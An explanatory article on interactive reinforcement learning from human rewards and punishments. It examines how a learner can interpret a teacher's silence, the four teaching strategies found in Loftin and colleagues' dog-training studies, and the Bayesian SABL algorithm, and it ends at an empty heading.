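# Human teaching strategies in reinforcement learning and what learners infer from silence

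## How does a machine learn from a person's rewards and punishments?

Interactive reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program or robot (the learner) through the reactions of a person (the teacher) who watches it work. In the simplest version, the teacher has one button for reward and another for punishment, and the learner changes its behaviour according to which one she presses. She does not need to know how to program or be able to do the task herself. Teachers often press neither button, and the learner must then either interpret the silence or ignore it. What it can infer from silence depends on the teacher's habits, which differ from person to person.

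In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers a small training game that shows the difficulty clearly. A cartoon dog stands in the middle of the screen. Every two seconds a rat comes in from one of the four edges, and the dog runs towards an edge. If the dog picks the rat's edge, the rat flees; if not, the rat gets into the field and vanishes. The volunteer has to teach the dog to chase the rats away. Suppose a rat comes in from the left, the dog runs to the right, and the volunteer gives no reward or punishment.

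The program that moves the dog cannot detect that the dog went the wrong way, though anyone watching can. It has no built-in rule that dogs should chase rats, so as far as it can tell, the teacher might want the dog to keep its distance. Only her button presses can show which she wants, and she didn't press a button this time.

The trainer may be teaching the dog the way many owners train real ones, with plenty of treats and little punishment. In that case, the missing treat means the action was wrong. If she instead reacts only to mistakes, the same silence means the action was right. Loftin and colleagues take both readings from dog training and sort teachers into four strategies, according to whether they usually respond to correct actions, incorrect ones, both or neither. The silence may also mean nothing, since two seconds is short enough that she may have been looking for the button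 or out of the window.

### Situations, actions and policies

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the learner observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Nobody shows it the right action, so it has to try different actions, including some that look unpromising at first, and see what reward follows.

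The machine learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. For the cartoon dog, rats come from three points along each of four edges, which makes twelve situations, and the policy lists which edge the dog runs to in each one. There are 4 to the power of 12 possible policies, or nearly 17 million. The one the teacher has in mind is called the target policy.

Her feedback is evaluative, meaning it indicates whether the learner's action was good or bad but not what the learner should have done instead. In the dog game, a reward therefore gives more information than a punishment. If the teacher never errs, a reward settles one of the list's twelve entries, while a punishment rules out one edge and leaves three. Silence could be as informative as either, provided the learner knew which one it stood for. If silence means "fine", a learner that ignores it loses as much information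 as it would by ignoring a reward.

### A reward in the task and a reward from a person

Most reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of a person's reactions. A designer writes this formula in advance to set what each outcome is worth, and the program uses it to compute the reward at every step. A video game's score can serve as a reward function. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated taxi that earns 6 points for picking up a passenger, loses 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car, and gets 0 for every other move. The designers set that zero as part of the task, so driving along an empty street is always worth nothing in itself.

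A teacher's silence has no such definition, because she did not choose any number, not even zero. This is the difference between the two kinds of reward that matters most for what follows. It is easy to miss because a missing button press and a reward of zero can look exactly the same in a computer's log.

One reason to learn from a person, even though she is much harder to interpret than a formula, is that the formula may be too hard to write. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself. Their example is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like things put away. The owners could hardly write that as a formula, but they can recognize a misplaced cup. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent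 Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the teacher to a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

Standard reinforcement learning relies on a reward function that stays the same throughout training, but people's feedback changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a system from 2011 in which the teacher's buttons delivered +0.5 or −0.5 and the program recorded 0 whenever she pressed neither. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback. Such a system cannot tell whether a zero came from a teacher who was content, displeased or busy.

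### What "implicit feedback" has meant

Researchers use the term "implicit feedback" for several things a teacher conveys without pressing a button. Loftin and colleagues use it for the absence of a button press. Cui and colleagues use it for facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other reactions that people do not aim at the machine, and they note that other researchers have applied it to magnetic signals from the body. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), the robotics researcher gives an example of Cui and colleagues' usage: a robot hands someone an object and the person puts it aside, which suggests that it was the wrong thing to hand over just then. In *Towards Better Robot Learners* (2025), Candon also reserves the term for non-verbal behaviour.

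The two usages describe different problems. A camera can record a smile, and a program can measure how long it lasted, although Cui and colleagues warn that it could express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. A missing button press has no features to measure, so the learner can tell one from another only by the situation, the action, and how this teacher has responded before.

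Asking whether the feedback was deliberate doesn't help much either. Metz and colleagues report a common classification in which explicit feedback is what a person gives consciously and implicit feedback is what a machine picks up indirectly, for instance from the person's face. Withholding a treat on purpose fits neither category very well, because the teacher means to communicate but does so by doing nothing.

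From here on, "silence" means that the teacher gave neither a reward nor a punishment after an action, regardless of her facial expression. "Explicit feedback" means a reward or punishment that she gave. Many of the papers call the teacher the "trainer".

### One-step tasks and sequential tasks

The dog game has a convenient property. Wherever the dog runs, the next rat comes from wherever it was going to come from anyway. The learner's action affects the feedback it gets now and has no influence on the situation it meets next. Researchers call such a task a contextual bandit. ("Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine; the context is the situation that the learner sees before it picks a lever.)

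In a sequential task, each action affects what comes next. Loftin and colleagues also tested their methods on a task of this kind, a 15-by-15 grid in which a simulated teacher wants the learner to reach a certain square and perhaps avoid certain obstacles on the way. A step to the left puts the learner on a different square with different choices, and whether the step was good depends on where it leads.

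Silence is easier to interpret in the bandit task, because each silence belongs to one run of the dog, and the run ends before the next rat appears. A person guiding a robot across a room may wait to react until it arrives somewhere, so her silence after a single step could be a judgment of that step or could just mean she is still waiting. The sequential task, however, has structure that the learner can use. The grid had 48 possible goals and four possible combinations of obstacles to avoid, so the learner had to choose among only 192 policies, and it could use feedback on one square to learn about many others. In the dog game, the twelve entries are unrelated unless the designer builds in a connection, so what the dog learns about rats from the left doesn't otherwise help it with rats from above.

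### Bayes' rule in odds form

A learner that treats silence as information needs a way to weigh uncertain evidence. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 5 equals odds of 1 to 4.

Suppose that a traveller wakes up in a city where it rains on one night in five. Before she looks outside, the odds that it rained last night are 1 to 4. She opens the curtains and sees a wet street. After a rainy night the street is wet 90% of the time. After a dry night it is wet 15% of the time, because the city sometimes washes it. A wet street is therefore 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 times as probable if it rained as if it did not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule tells her to multiply by it:

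odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Then she notices that the roof of a parked car is dry. Suppose a dry roof is a quarter as likely after rain as after a dry night, whatever the state of the street. She multiplies the odds by ¼, and they drop to 6 to 16, or about 27%. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. If rain is as common on Tuesdays as on other days, the fact that it is Tuesday has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

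In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The formula follows from the ordinary version of Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the same equation for "not H" cancels P(E), so we don't need to know how common wet streets are overall.

The dog's program can reason in the same way about a button press. Before any feedback, it has no reason to prefer one edge to another, so the odds that any particular edge is correct are 1 to 3. If the teacher misjudges one action in ten and presses reward only for actions she judges correct, a reward is nine times as probable after a correct run as after an incorrect one. This holds even if she often forgets to press, because forgetting reduces both probabilities by the same proportion. One reward raises the odds to 9 to 3, a probability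 of 75%. If her mistakes are independent, a second reward for the same run raises them to 81 to 3, or about 96%.

### Three ways to handle silence

When the teacher presses nothing, a learner can ignore the step, record a reward of zero, or infer something from the silence. Loftin and colleagues built simple programs that take the first two approaches, to compare with their own methods. Both programs count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, keep an average for every combination of situation and action, and choose the action with the highest average. M−0 ignores silence, imitating TAMER, a well-known framework for learning from button presses. M+0 records zeros, as an early chat-room agent called COBOT did.

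Counting a teacher's silence as zero can gradually erase what she has taught. For example, a dog earns one reward for running left at a rat on the left, then makes the same correct run four more times while its satisfied teacher presses nothing. In M−0, which ignores silence, the average for that run stays at 1. In M+0, which counts silence as zero, the average falls to 0.2 and keeps falling towards 0, the value the program also gives to an edge the dog has never tried. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, points out that zero is better than −1, which is a reason to keep the action, but worse than +1, which is a reason to change it, so it is unclear which reason should win. The paper extends this objection to the whole scale. If a teacher can say both "ok" and "good", a programmer could code them as +1 and +3 or as +1 and +17, and nothing she said favours either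 choice.

A learner can also treat silence as evidence about what the teacher wants and weigh it by Bayes' rule. Loftin et al. (2014) took this approach in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* because some teachers use a lack of feedback to indicate whether an action was correct. The learner needs one more likelihood ratio, which is the probability that this teacher stays silent after a correct action divided by the probability that she stays silent after an incorrect one. The ratio is below 1 for a teacher who mostly rewards, so silence counts against the action, and above 1 for a teacher who mostly punishes, so silence counts in the action's favour. Ignoring silence is right only when the ratio is 1, meaning the teacher is as likely to stay silent after a correct action as after an incorrect one. We can find out whether many teachers are like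 that only by watching them teach.

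## What are the four teaching strategies, and how often do people use them?

Loftin and colleagues watched several hundred people teach the cartoon dog online. Some were volunteers, many of whom trained real dogs. The rest were paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. The researchers knew which edge was correct each time, so they could count how often teachers stayed silent after correct runs and after incorrect ones.

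### Sorting teachers by two numbers

The count gives two numbers for each training session. μ+ ("mu plus") is the share of correct actions after which the teacher stayed silent, and μ− is the same share for incorrect actions. A low number means she usually responded. Suppose the teacher pressed nothing after 4 of the dog's 40 correct runs and 15 of its 20 incorrect ones. Then μ+ is 4/40 = 0.10 and μ− is 15/20 = 0.75.

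Loftin and colleagues set the cutoff for both numbers at one half, which makes this teacher reward-focused. The table shows all four strategies, each with an everyday example.

| | Usually responds to incorrect actions (μ− below ½) | Usually silent after incorrect actions (μ− above ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Usually responds to correct actions (μ+ below ½) | Balanced: a driving instructor who says "good" or "no" after every manoeuvre | Reward-focused: a dog owner who gives a treat for every correct sit and otherwise waits |
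| Usually silent after correct actions (μ+ above ½) | Punishment-focused: a piano teacher who taps the lid at each wrong note and otherwise just listens | Inactive: a babysitter who is on the phone |

Each label applies to one training session, so someone who trained three dogs gets three labels, which may differ. The labels also describe what a teacher did, not why, so someone who ignores mistakes on principle gets the same label as someone who didn't notice the punishment button.

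The cutoff of one half is arbitrary, and the resulting labels can hide how informative a teacher's silence is. A teacher who stays silent after 45% of correct actions and 5% of incorrect ones counts as balanced because both numbers are below one half, yet her silence is nine times as probable after a correct action as after an incorrect one. A teacher who stays silent after 49% of correct actions and 51% of incorrect ones counts as reward-focused, but her silence carries almost no information about whether an action was correct. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher labeled balanced may still lean toward one kind of feedback. The number of balanced sessions is therefore not a count of the sessions in which silence was uninformative.

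### The link to operant conditioning

The four strategies have their roots in operant conditioning, a concept that the psychologist B. F. Skinner introduced in the 1930s. It concerns how the consequences of a behaviour make that behaviour more or less frequent. A reward (textbooks usually say "reinforcement") is any consequence that makes the behaviour more frequent, and a punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. "Positive" means that the trainer adds something and "negative" that she takes something away, which gives four categories:

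- Positive reward (R+) adds something pleasant, such as a treat.
- Negative reward (R−) removes something unpleasant, as when a car's alarm stops because the driver has fastened the seat belt.
- Positive punishment (P+) adds something unpleasant, such as a scolding.
- Negative punishment (P−) removes something pleasant, such as a favourite toy.

Loftin and colleagues match each teaching strategy to a pair of these categories, though they call the correspondence rough. Balanced teachers use R+/P+, reward-focused teachers use R+/P−, punishment-focused teachers use R−/P+ and inactive teachers use R−/P−. The signs are easy to confuse because the plus in R+ means adding something, while the plus in μ+ refers to correct actions.

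The match works well for the two buttons, since one adds something pleasant and the other something unpleasant. It works less well for silence. When a reward-focused teacher withholds a treat after a mistake, she takes nothing away from the dog, because the dog never had the treat. Her silence resembles at least as much what behaviour analysts call extinction, in which a behaviour stops earning a reward and gradually fades. Even extinction fits only if the dog has earned treats for the same behaviour before, which isn't the case when it runs the wrong way for the first time.

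The R− label for a punishment-focused teacher's silence is easier to defend. Behaviour analysts also use the term negative reinforcement when an animal does something to avoid an unpleasant event, so a dog that runs the correct way to avoid a scolding would qualify. The R−/P− label does not fit the inactive teacher, who does nothing after either a correct or an incorrect run, so the dog cannot tell the difference. The label implies that she takes away something unpleasant after a correct run and something pleasant after an incorrect one.

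This doesn't affect the counts, which depend only on μ+ and μ−, but it makes "punishment" an imprecise name for a silence that Loftin and colleagues treat as evidence.

### What the volunteers and the paid workers did

The volunteers came from a game design class at North Carolina State University, the university's computer science mailing list and two online dog-training communities, one of them a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement methods. They first answered questions about their experience with dogs and went through a tutorial. Each session started with an untrained dog. The researchers kept only the sessions in which the teacher pressed a button to declare the training complete, which left 227 sessions from 105 people. About 40% of participants never finished a session, so we know little about how the least patient teachers behave.

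The Mechanical Turk workers played the same game for 25 cents, plus a bonus if the dog's policy reached 90% accuracy. In the first three Turk studies, the researchers varied the learner's appearance. In the other five, they always used a dog and varied the size of the bonus and what the teacher could see or hear. The percentages and the totals for the Turk studies below come from adding up the published counts.

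| Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers (227) | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Turk studies 1 to 3 (519) | 446 (86%) | 59 (11%) | 4 (1%) | 10 (2%) |
| Turk studies 4 to 8 (209) | 167 (80%) | 32 (15%) | 3 (1%) | 7 (3%) |

Punishment-focused teaching was rare everywhere, occurring in 13 of 955 sessions. If these teachers are typical, few people use silence mainly to show approval. Nearly all the other teachers responded either to most actions or mostly to correct ones.

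Reward-focused teaching was much more common in some groups than in others. It accounted for 55% of the volunteers' sessions, but only 14% (25 of 178) of the sessions in which Turk workers trained the same cartoon dog for the basic bonus.

Recruitment probably explains much of the gap. Members of a Facebook group about positive reinforcement are likely to reward correct behaviour and ignore the rest, and one volunteer described this approach as "I tried to Reward only." Judged by the first half of each session, the first volunteer study had 71 balanced sessions and 64 reward-focused ones, while the second had 19 and 62. The reward-focused majority among the volunteers therefore comes entirely from the second study, in which all but four participants had experience of training dogs.

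The Turk figures are also biased, probably in the opposite direction. Loftin and colleagues dropped every Turk session in which the dog failed to reach 50% accuracy, to exclude people who did the bare minimum for their pay. In some sessions, however, the learner ignored silence. Such a learner gets no information from a reward-focused teacher after a mistake, so it learns more slowly and is more likely to miss the 50% mark. The filter may therefore have removed some conscientious reward-focused teachers along with the idle workers. The bonus could have biased the figures in the same direction, because someone who earns money when the dog learns has a reason to press a button after every run.

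The number of people who took part in the Turk sessions is unclear. The journal article lists 444 participants for the first three studies, but Loftin and colleagues give 211 in *Learning Something from Nothing*. The strategy counts support the claim that people teach differently and that both balanced and reward-focused teaching are common, but they can't be used to estimate what share of the general public would teach in either way.

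### What might make a teacher choose one strategy over another?

Dog-training experience was the only factor with a statistically significant effect on strategy, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than 5% of the time. Loftin and colleagues asked the volunteers to rate their experience on a four-point scale from none to expert. In the first volunteer study, people with more experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy, and people with none were more likely to use a balanced one. The relationship looked weaker in the second study, which had almost no inexperienced people for comparison.

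Even the significant result is weaker than it appears. The volunteers averaged about two sessions each, and two sessions from a trainer who taught both of her dogs the same way are not independent evidence. If the test counted sessions, as the tables of strategies do, it overstated the amount of evidence. People also choose whether to take up dog training, so those who dislike punishing may be more likely to join a positive-reinforcement group.

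The researchers expected the learner's appearance to matter, because people might hesitate to punish a dog. They had Turk workers train a dog to chase rats, a robot to chase batteries, a snake to chase birds or a plain arrow to chase squares. The reward-focused share was 14% for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow. They tested for differences in strategies between the dog and the robot and between the snake and the arrow, and found no significant difference in either case. Among reward-focused workers without dog-training experience, more seemed to be training the dog than the robot. Loftin and colleagues suggest empathy with the dog may be the reason, but they call the evidence weak.

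The remaining Turk studies tried three other changes. In some, the screen displayed what percentage of the dog's policy was currently correct. In others, the dog gave a cry when the teacher punished it. The researchers also raised the bonus from 25 to 75 cents. These are the shares of sessions that were reward-focused:

| | 25-cent bonus | 75-cent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 14% (25 of 178) | 10% (5 of 52) |
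| Accuracy displayed | 8% (3 of 38) | 15% (7 of 48) |
| Dog cries when punished | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (11 of 46) |

With the smaller bonus, the difference in strategies between the accuracy display and the cry had a p-value of 0.25. If neither change affected strategy, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about a quarter of such experiments. With the larger bonus, a comparison of all three versions gave a p-value of 0.35. Loftin and colleagues do not report a test of whether the size of the bonus affected strategy.

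They nonetheless conclude that both the accuracy display and the cry made people more likely to be reward-focused. Their figures don't support this for the display, since sessions with it were less often reward-focused at one bonus and more often at the other. The evidence for the cry is stronger, though far from settled. With the cry, 24% of sessions were reward-focused at each bonus, compared with 13% for the ordinary game across both bonuses. The researchers could not check whether people had their speakers on, so the effect on those who heard the dog could be larger. A study with a few hundred teachers and a sound check could settle the question cheaply.

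### Teachers who change their strategy

A teacher's strategy is useful to a learner only if the teacher keeps it long enough for the learner to learn from it. To check whether people kept the same strategy, Loftin and colleagues split each volunteer session in half by time and labeled the strategy in each half separately. The label stayed the same in 122 of 144 sessions (84.7%) in the first volunteer study and in 76 of 83 (about 92%) in the second.

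The most common change in the first study was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in ten sessions. The journal article gives this as 6.9%, while *Learning Something from Nothing* gives 15.6%. The first figure is a share of all 144 sessions, and the second is a share of the 64 that began as reward-focused. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these teachers wanted to protect what the dog had already learned. Once it was mostly right, they punished its remaining mistakes.

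Some of these changes may not be real. A dog that has learned well makes few mistakes in the second half of a session, so μ− depends on only a few runs. If the dog makes only three mistakes, punishing two of them instead of one changes the teacher's classification from reward-focused to balanced.

Participants can also change how they teach without their label changing. One participant rewarded every correct run at first, switched to occasional rewards as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. If the occasional rewards still covered more than half of the correct runs, the label would stay the same, even though silence always meant a mistake at the start and often followed a correct run by the end. Another participant gave up to five rewards for each early success and let mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task, then punished mistakes once the dog should have learned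 it. Loftin and colleagues note that in cases like these silence goes from disapproval to something neutral or even approving, but their model treats the strategy as fixed.

Researchers disagree about whether teachers fall silent more often as training goes on. Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, that people give less feedback as learning progresses because they get bored or tired. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal expected the same in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* but found the opposite. Their participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, some said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping.

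How much feedback people give may depend more on the learner's mistakes than on how much time has passed. According to *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), people tend to spend more time teaching a robot that makes errors and to give it more detailed feedback. If so, a learner that improves will receive less feedback even if its teacher is neither bored nor using silence to show approval.

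### More praise than blame

Thomaz and colleagues also found that people lean towards positive feedback. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. At any moment, participants could use the mouse to send Sophie a message between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8% of a participant's messages were positive. Most participants already gave mainly positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie could do the task. This doesn't fit the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie was earning more praise as she improved.

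A teacher who gives mostly praise may not be using a reward-focused strategy, because the share of praise also depends on how often the learner is right. In the dog game, an untrained dog guesses the correct edge one time in four. A balanced teacher who stays silent after a tenth of all actions (μ+ = μ− = 0.1) will reward 22.5% of the dog's runs and punish 67.5%, so a quarter of her feedback is positive. A strongly reward-focused teacher (μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9) will also reward 22.5% but punish only 7.5%, so three quarters of her feedback is positive. Once the dog is right nine times in ten, the positive share is 90% for the balanced teacher and about 99% for the reward-focused one. Only feedback from early in training, while the learner still makes many mistakes, can separate the two strategies well, so the first quarter of Sophie's training is the most useful part of the experiment.

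The share of positive messages does not prove that participants ignored mistakes, because some of those messages were hints about what to do next, which raise the share however a teacher treats errors. Participants could attach a message to an object, and 15 of the 18 sent positive ones about the bowl or the baking tray while it stood empty on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing with the object that deserved praise, so Thomaz and colleagues conclude that people were pointing to what Sophie should pick up.

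Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why people praise more than they punish. People may treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and several participants did say that it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may give up on negative feedback because Sophie doesn't visibly react to it. The second explanation suggests that people would punish a learner more if it reacted. The crying dog reacted at once, and its teachers, if anything, punished it less. But a cry is a poor test, because it shows that the punishment hurt, not that it worked. A dog that turned round and ran back to the middle would be a better test.

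In a pilot experiment reported in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, so the learner could not improve in response to feedback. Each person watched four recordings with a cute face on the robot's screen and four with a plainer one, and could press a key for positive or negative feedback as often as they liked. Although each set of four had two successes and two failures, people gave on average 2.65 positive responses for each negative one to the cute robot and 1.71 to the plainer one.

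The effect of the face is much less certain. Ratios varied widely between people, and the p-value was 0.061 on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the expected direction. Eggers and colleagues say they can't confidently claim an effect. Together with the similar results for the dog, robot, snake and arrow, this suggests that a learner's appearance has at most a modest influence on its teacher.

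### What newer studies add

Other recent studies examine how teachers' judgments differ but don't count how often people use the four strategies. In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 46 passers-by in a university building to rate simulated robots that assembled nuts or prepared coffee. The ratings correlated more with people's education and experience with robots than with their teaching experience. As in the dog game, people's backgrounds help predict their feedback, but teaching students doesn't seem to have the effect that training dogs did. The comparison is loose because *CHARM* measured how favourable the ratings were, not when people withheld them. The robot paused every 30 actions, and a blinking window prompted the person for a rating. Most people answered within about a second, so the design gave them little opportunity to stay silent.

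In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 participants watch a robot play Set, a game in which the player must find three cards that fit together under certain rules. Participants had to score every move from 1 to 10, so they could not stay silent. A wrong choice can be partly right if it includes one or two cards from the solution or if its three cards satisfy some of the rules. Nine participants gave credit only for cards from the solution, seven only for satisfying rules, and the other twenty for both.

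Computing μ+ and μ− requires the researcher to divide the learner's actions into correct and incorrect, and assumes that the teacher divides them the same way. This is easy in the dog game, because the dog either runs at the rat or doesn't. In Set, two teachers could both follow the rule "praise good moves and ignore bad ones" but fall silent after different moves. A researcher who counted only complete solutions as correct might conclude that one of them was careless.

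Counting button presses also leaves out the teacher's reasons. In *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026), 34 people watched videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm early, midway and late in training. After each video, they described how they would help the robot. Hilpert and colleagues sorted the 204 answers by theme, one of which was withholding, a deliberate choice not to interfere. They also identified two broader strategies in which the teacher stands back. In "laissez-faire", the teacher lets the robot explore on its own, and in "satisfied supervision", the teacher stops because the robot appears to have mastered the task.

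Under Loftin and colleagues' rule, both of these teachers would count as inactive. The satisfied one is silent because the robot is doing well, while the laissez-faire one may be silent even though it is doing badly. Hilpert and colleagues note that laissez-faire can even mean that a teacher has run out of ideas. Their participants never taught a live robot, so we don't know how many would have held back in practice. The example given for withholding is also weaker than the label suggests, because that participant promised not to move anything around once the robot had started to learn the best path, and this promise doesn't cover praise.

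## What does silence tell a learner that knows its teacher's strategy?

A learner that knows how often its teacher stays silent after correct actions and after incorrect ones can calculate how much each silence should change its beliefs. These two rates could come from watching the teacher train several dogs. Real learners seldom know the rates in advance and must estimate them while learning the task, but the calculation is easier to follow if we assume they are known.

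### From a judgment to a button press

Loftin and colleagues split the teacher's response into two steps. She first judges whether the action fits her target policy, and she gets this wrong with probability ε. If she judged the action correct, she then stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. If she judged it incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment.

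After a correct action, the teacher may recognize that it was correct and stay silent, which has probability (1 − ε)μ+, or mistake it for an error and stay silent, which has probability εμ−. The probability of silence is the sum of the two. Each button press can come about in only one way, because she presses reward only when she thinks the action was correct and punishment only when she thinks it was wrong.

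| Teacher's response | After a correct action | After an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Loftin and colleagues gave one of their simulated teachers a strongly reward-focused strategy, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. This teacher rewards 85.5% of correct actions, punishes 0.5% by mistake and stays silent after 14%. It stays silent after 86% of incorrect actions, punishes 9.5% and rewards 4.5% by mistake. The error rate ε is realistic, since Loftin and colleagues estimated an average of 0.085 for their volunteers and 0.034 for the Turk workers who trained a dog or a robot.

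In this model, μ+ and μ− are defined by whether the teacher thinks an action is correct. The researchers calculated the rates for real teachers by whether the action was actually correct, so for the teacher above they would have found about 0.14 and 0.86 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Her errors bring the two rates closer together, which makes her look slightly less one-sided than she is.

### Which way silence points

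Subtracting one entry in the bottom row from the other shows whether silence is more common after correct or incorrect actions:

P(silence | correct) − P(silence | incorrect) = (1 − 2ε)(μ+ − μ−)

As long as the teacher is right more often than wrong, 1 − 2ε is positive, so silence is evidence for the action if μ+ is larger than μ− and evidence against it if μ+ is smaller. Errors do not reverse the difference, but they shrink it by a tenth at ε = 0.05 and by two fifths at ε = 0.2.

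At ε = ½ the difference disappears because the teacher's judgments are no better than coin flips, so her button presses carry no information either. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) found in simulations that learners relying on evaluative feedback coped with any error rate below one half and failed at one half or above. Above one half, a learner that knew ε could reverse everything its teacher told it, but one that trusted her would learn the wrong behaviour.

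The difference gives only the direction. How far a silence should move the learner depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the first entry in the row divided by the second:

likelihood ratio of silence = [(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−]

For a reward, the same division gives (1 − ε)/ε, because 1 − μ+ cancels. For a punishment, it gives ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, these ratios are 19 and 1/19, however often the teacher presses. A learner therefore needs to know its teacher's strategy only in order to interpret her silence.

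### The SABL algorithm

Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL, turns the table into a learning program. The designer supplies μ+, μ− and ε, and the program keeps one probability for every combination of situation and action, its current estimate that this action is the correct one there. It works as follows:

1. In every situation, give all actions the same probability.
2. Observe the situation and take the action with the highest probability.
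3. Wait for the step to end, and note whether the teacher rewarded, punished or stayed silent.
4. Go through all the actions and suppose, for each in turn, that it is the correct one. Multiply its probability by the probability of the teacher's response under that supposition. This comes from the "correct" column for the action that the learner took and from the "incorrect" column for all the others.
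5. Rescale the probabilities for this situation so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

If the teacher presses several buttons during one step, SABL uses only the last press, so she can correct a mistake by immediately pressing the other button.

In the dog game, SABL stores only 48 probabilities, four for each of the twelve situations, because it can update each situation separately. It doesn't need a record of past feedback, because the probabilities already reflect all of it.

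### One silence and four edges

A rat comes in from the left for the first time. The dog has no reason to prefer any edge, so each has a probability of 0.25. It happens to run right, and the teacher does nothing.

If she is the reward-focused teacher described above, SABL multiplies the probability for "right" by 0.14 and the probability for each of the other three edges by 0.86. The results are 0.035 for "right" and 0.215 for each of the others, which add up to 0.68. Dividing each result by this total gives "right" a probability of about 0.05 and each of the other edges about 0.32. The table shows the same calculation for other teachers, all with ε = 0.05.

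| Teacher | μ+ | μ− | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of the chosen edge after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.67 |
| Balanced, equal rates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Balanced, unequal rates | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Inactive, unequal rates | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

A reward from any of these teachers would have raised the chosen edge from 0.25 to 0.86, and a punishment would have lowered it to 0.02.

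With the reward-focused teacher, the dog can find the correct edge before she presses a button. After the first silence, it avoids running right. Suppose it runs up at the next rat from the left, then down at the one after, and she stays silent both times. The three edges it has tried now have a probability of 0.11 each, and "left" has 0.67, so the dog runs left the fourth time. If she rewards it, the probability of "left" rises to about 0.97. A learner that ignored silence would still have given each of the four edges a probability of 0.25 before that reward. If it also broke ties in a fixed order, it would have kept running right until she happened to press a button.

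SABL's choices can also be worked out by keeping score. Because the program multiplies ratios, it is enough to add up their logarithms, and in each situation SABL picks the action with the highest total:

score = (rewards − punishments) × ln[(1 − ε)/ε] + silences × ln(likelihood ratio of silence)

With ε = 0.05, each reward adds 2.94 points and each punishment subtracts 2.94. A silence subtracts 1.82 points if the teacher is the reward-focused one in the table, adds 1.82 if she is the punishment-focused one, and changes nothing if her two rates are equal.

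A programmer might try to get the same effect from M+0, the simple program that averages numerical rewards, by giving silence a nonzero value. Loftin and colleagues considered this but did not test it, and they point out a flaw. Suppose the teacher is punishment-focused and silence counts as +0.5. After one reward for correctly running left, four approving silences lower the average for "left" from 1 to 0.6, much as zeros would lower it. If the teacher once rewarded running up by mistake, "up" still averages 1, so the program switches to it. In SABL, each of the four silences would have strengthened "left".

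These inferences depend on SABL having the right strategy. Suppose the teacher is reward-focused but the designer has entered the numbers for a punishment-focused one. When the rat is on the left and the dog runs right, she stays silent, and SABL raises the probability that "right" is correct to 0.67. The dog therefore runs right the next time as well, she will probably be silent again, and the probability climbs to 0.93. Because SABL keeps repeating the action it rates most likely to be correct, simulated learners with this mix-up usually never found the correct policy. A designer who doesn't know the strategy can avoid this error by setting μ+ equal to μ−, but SABL then learns nothing from silence.

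### How much a silence is worth

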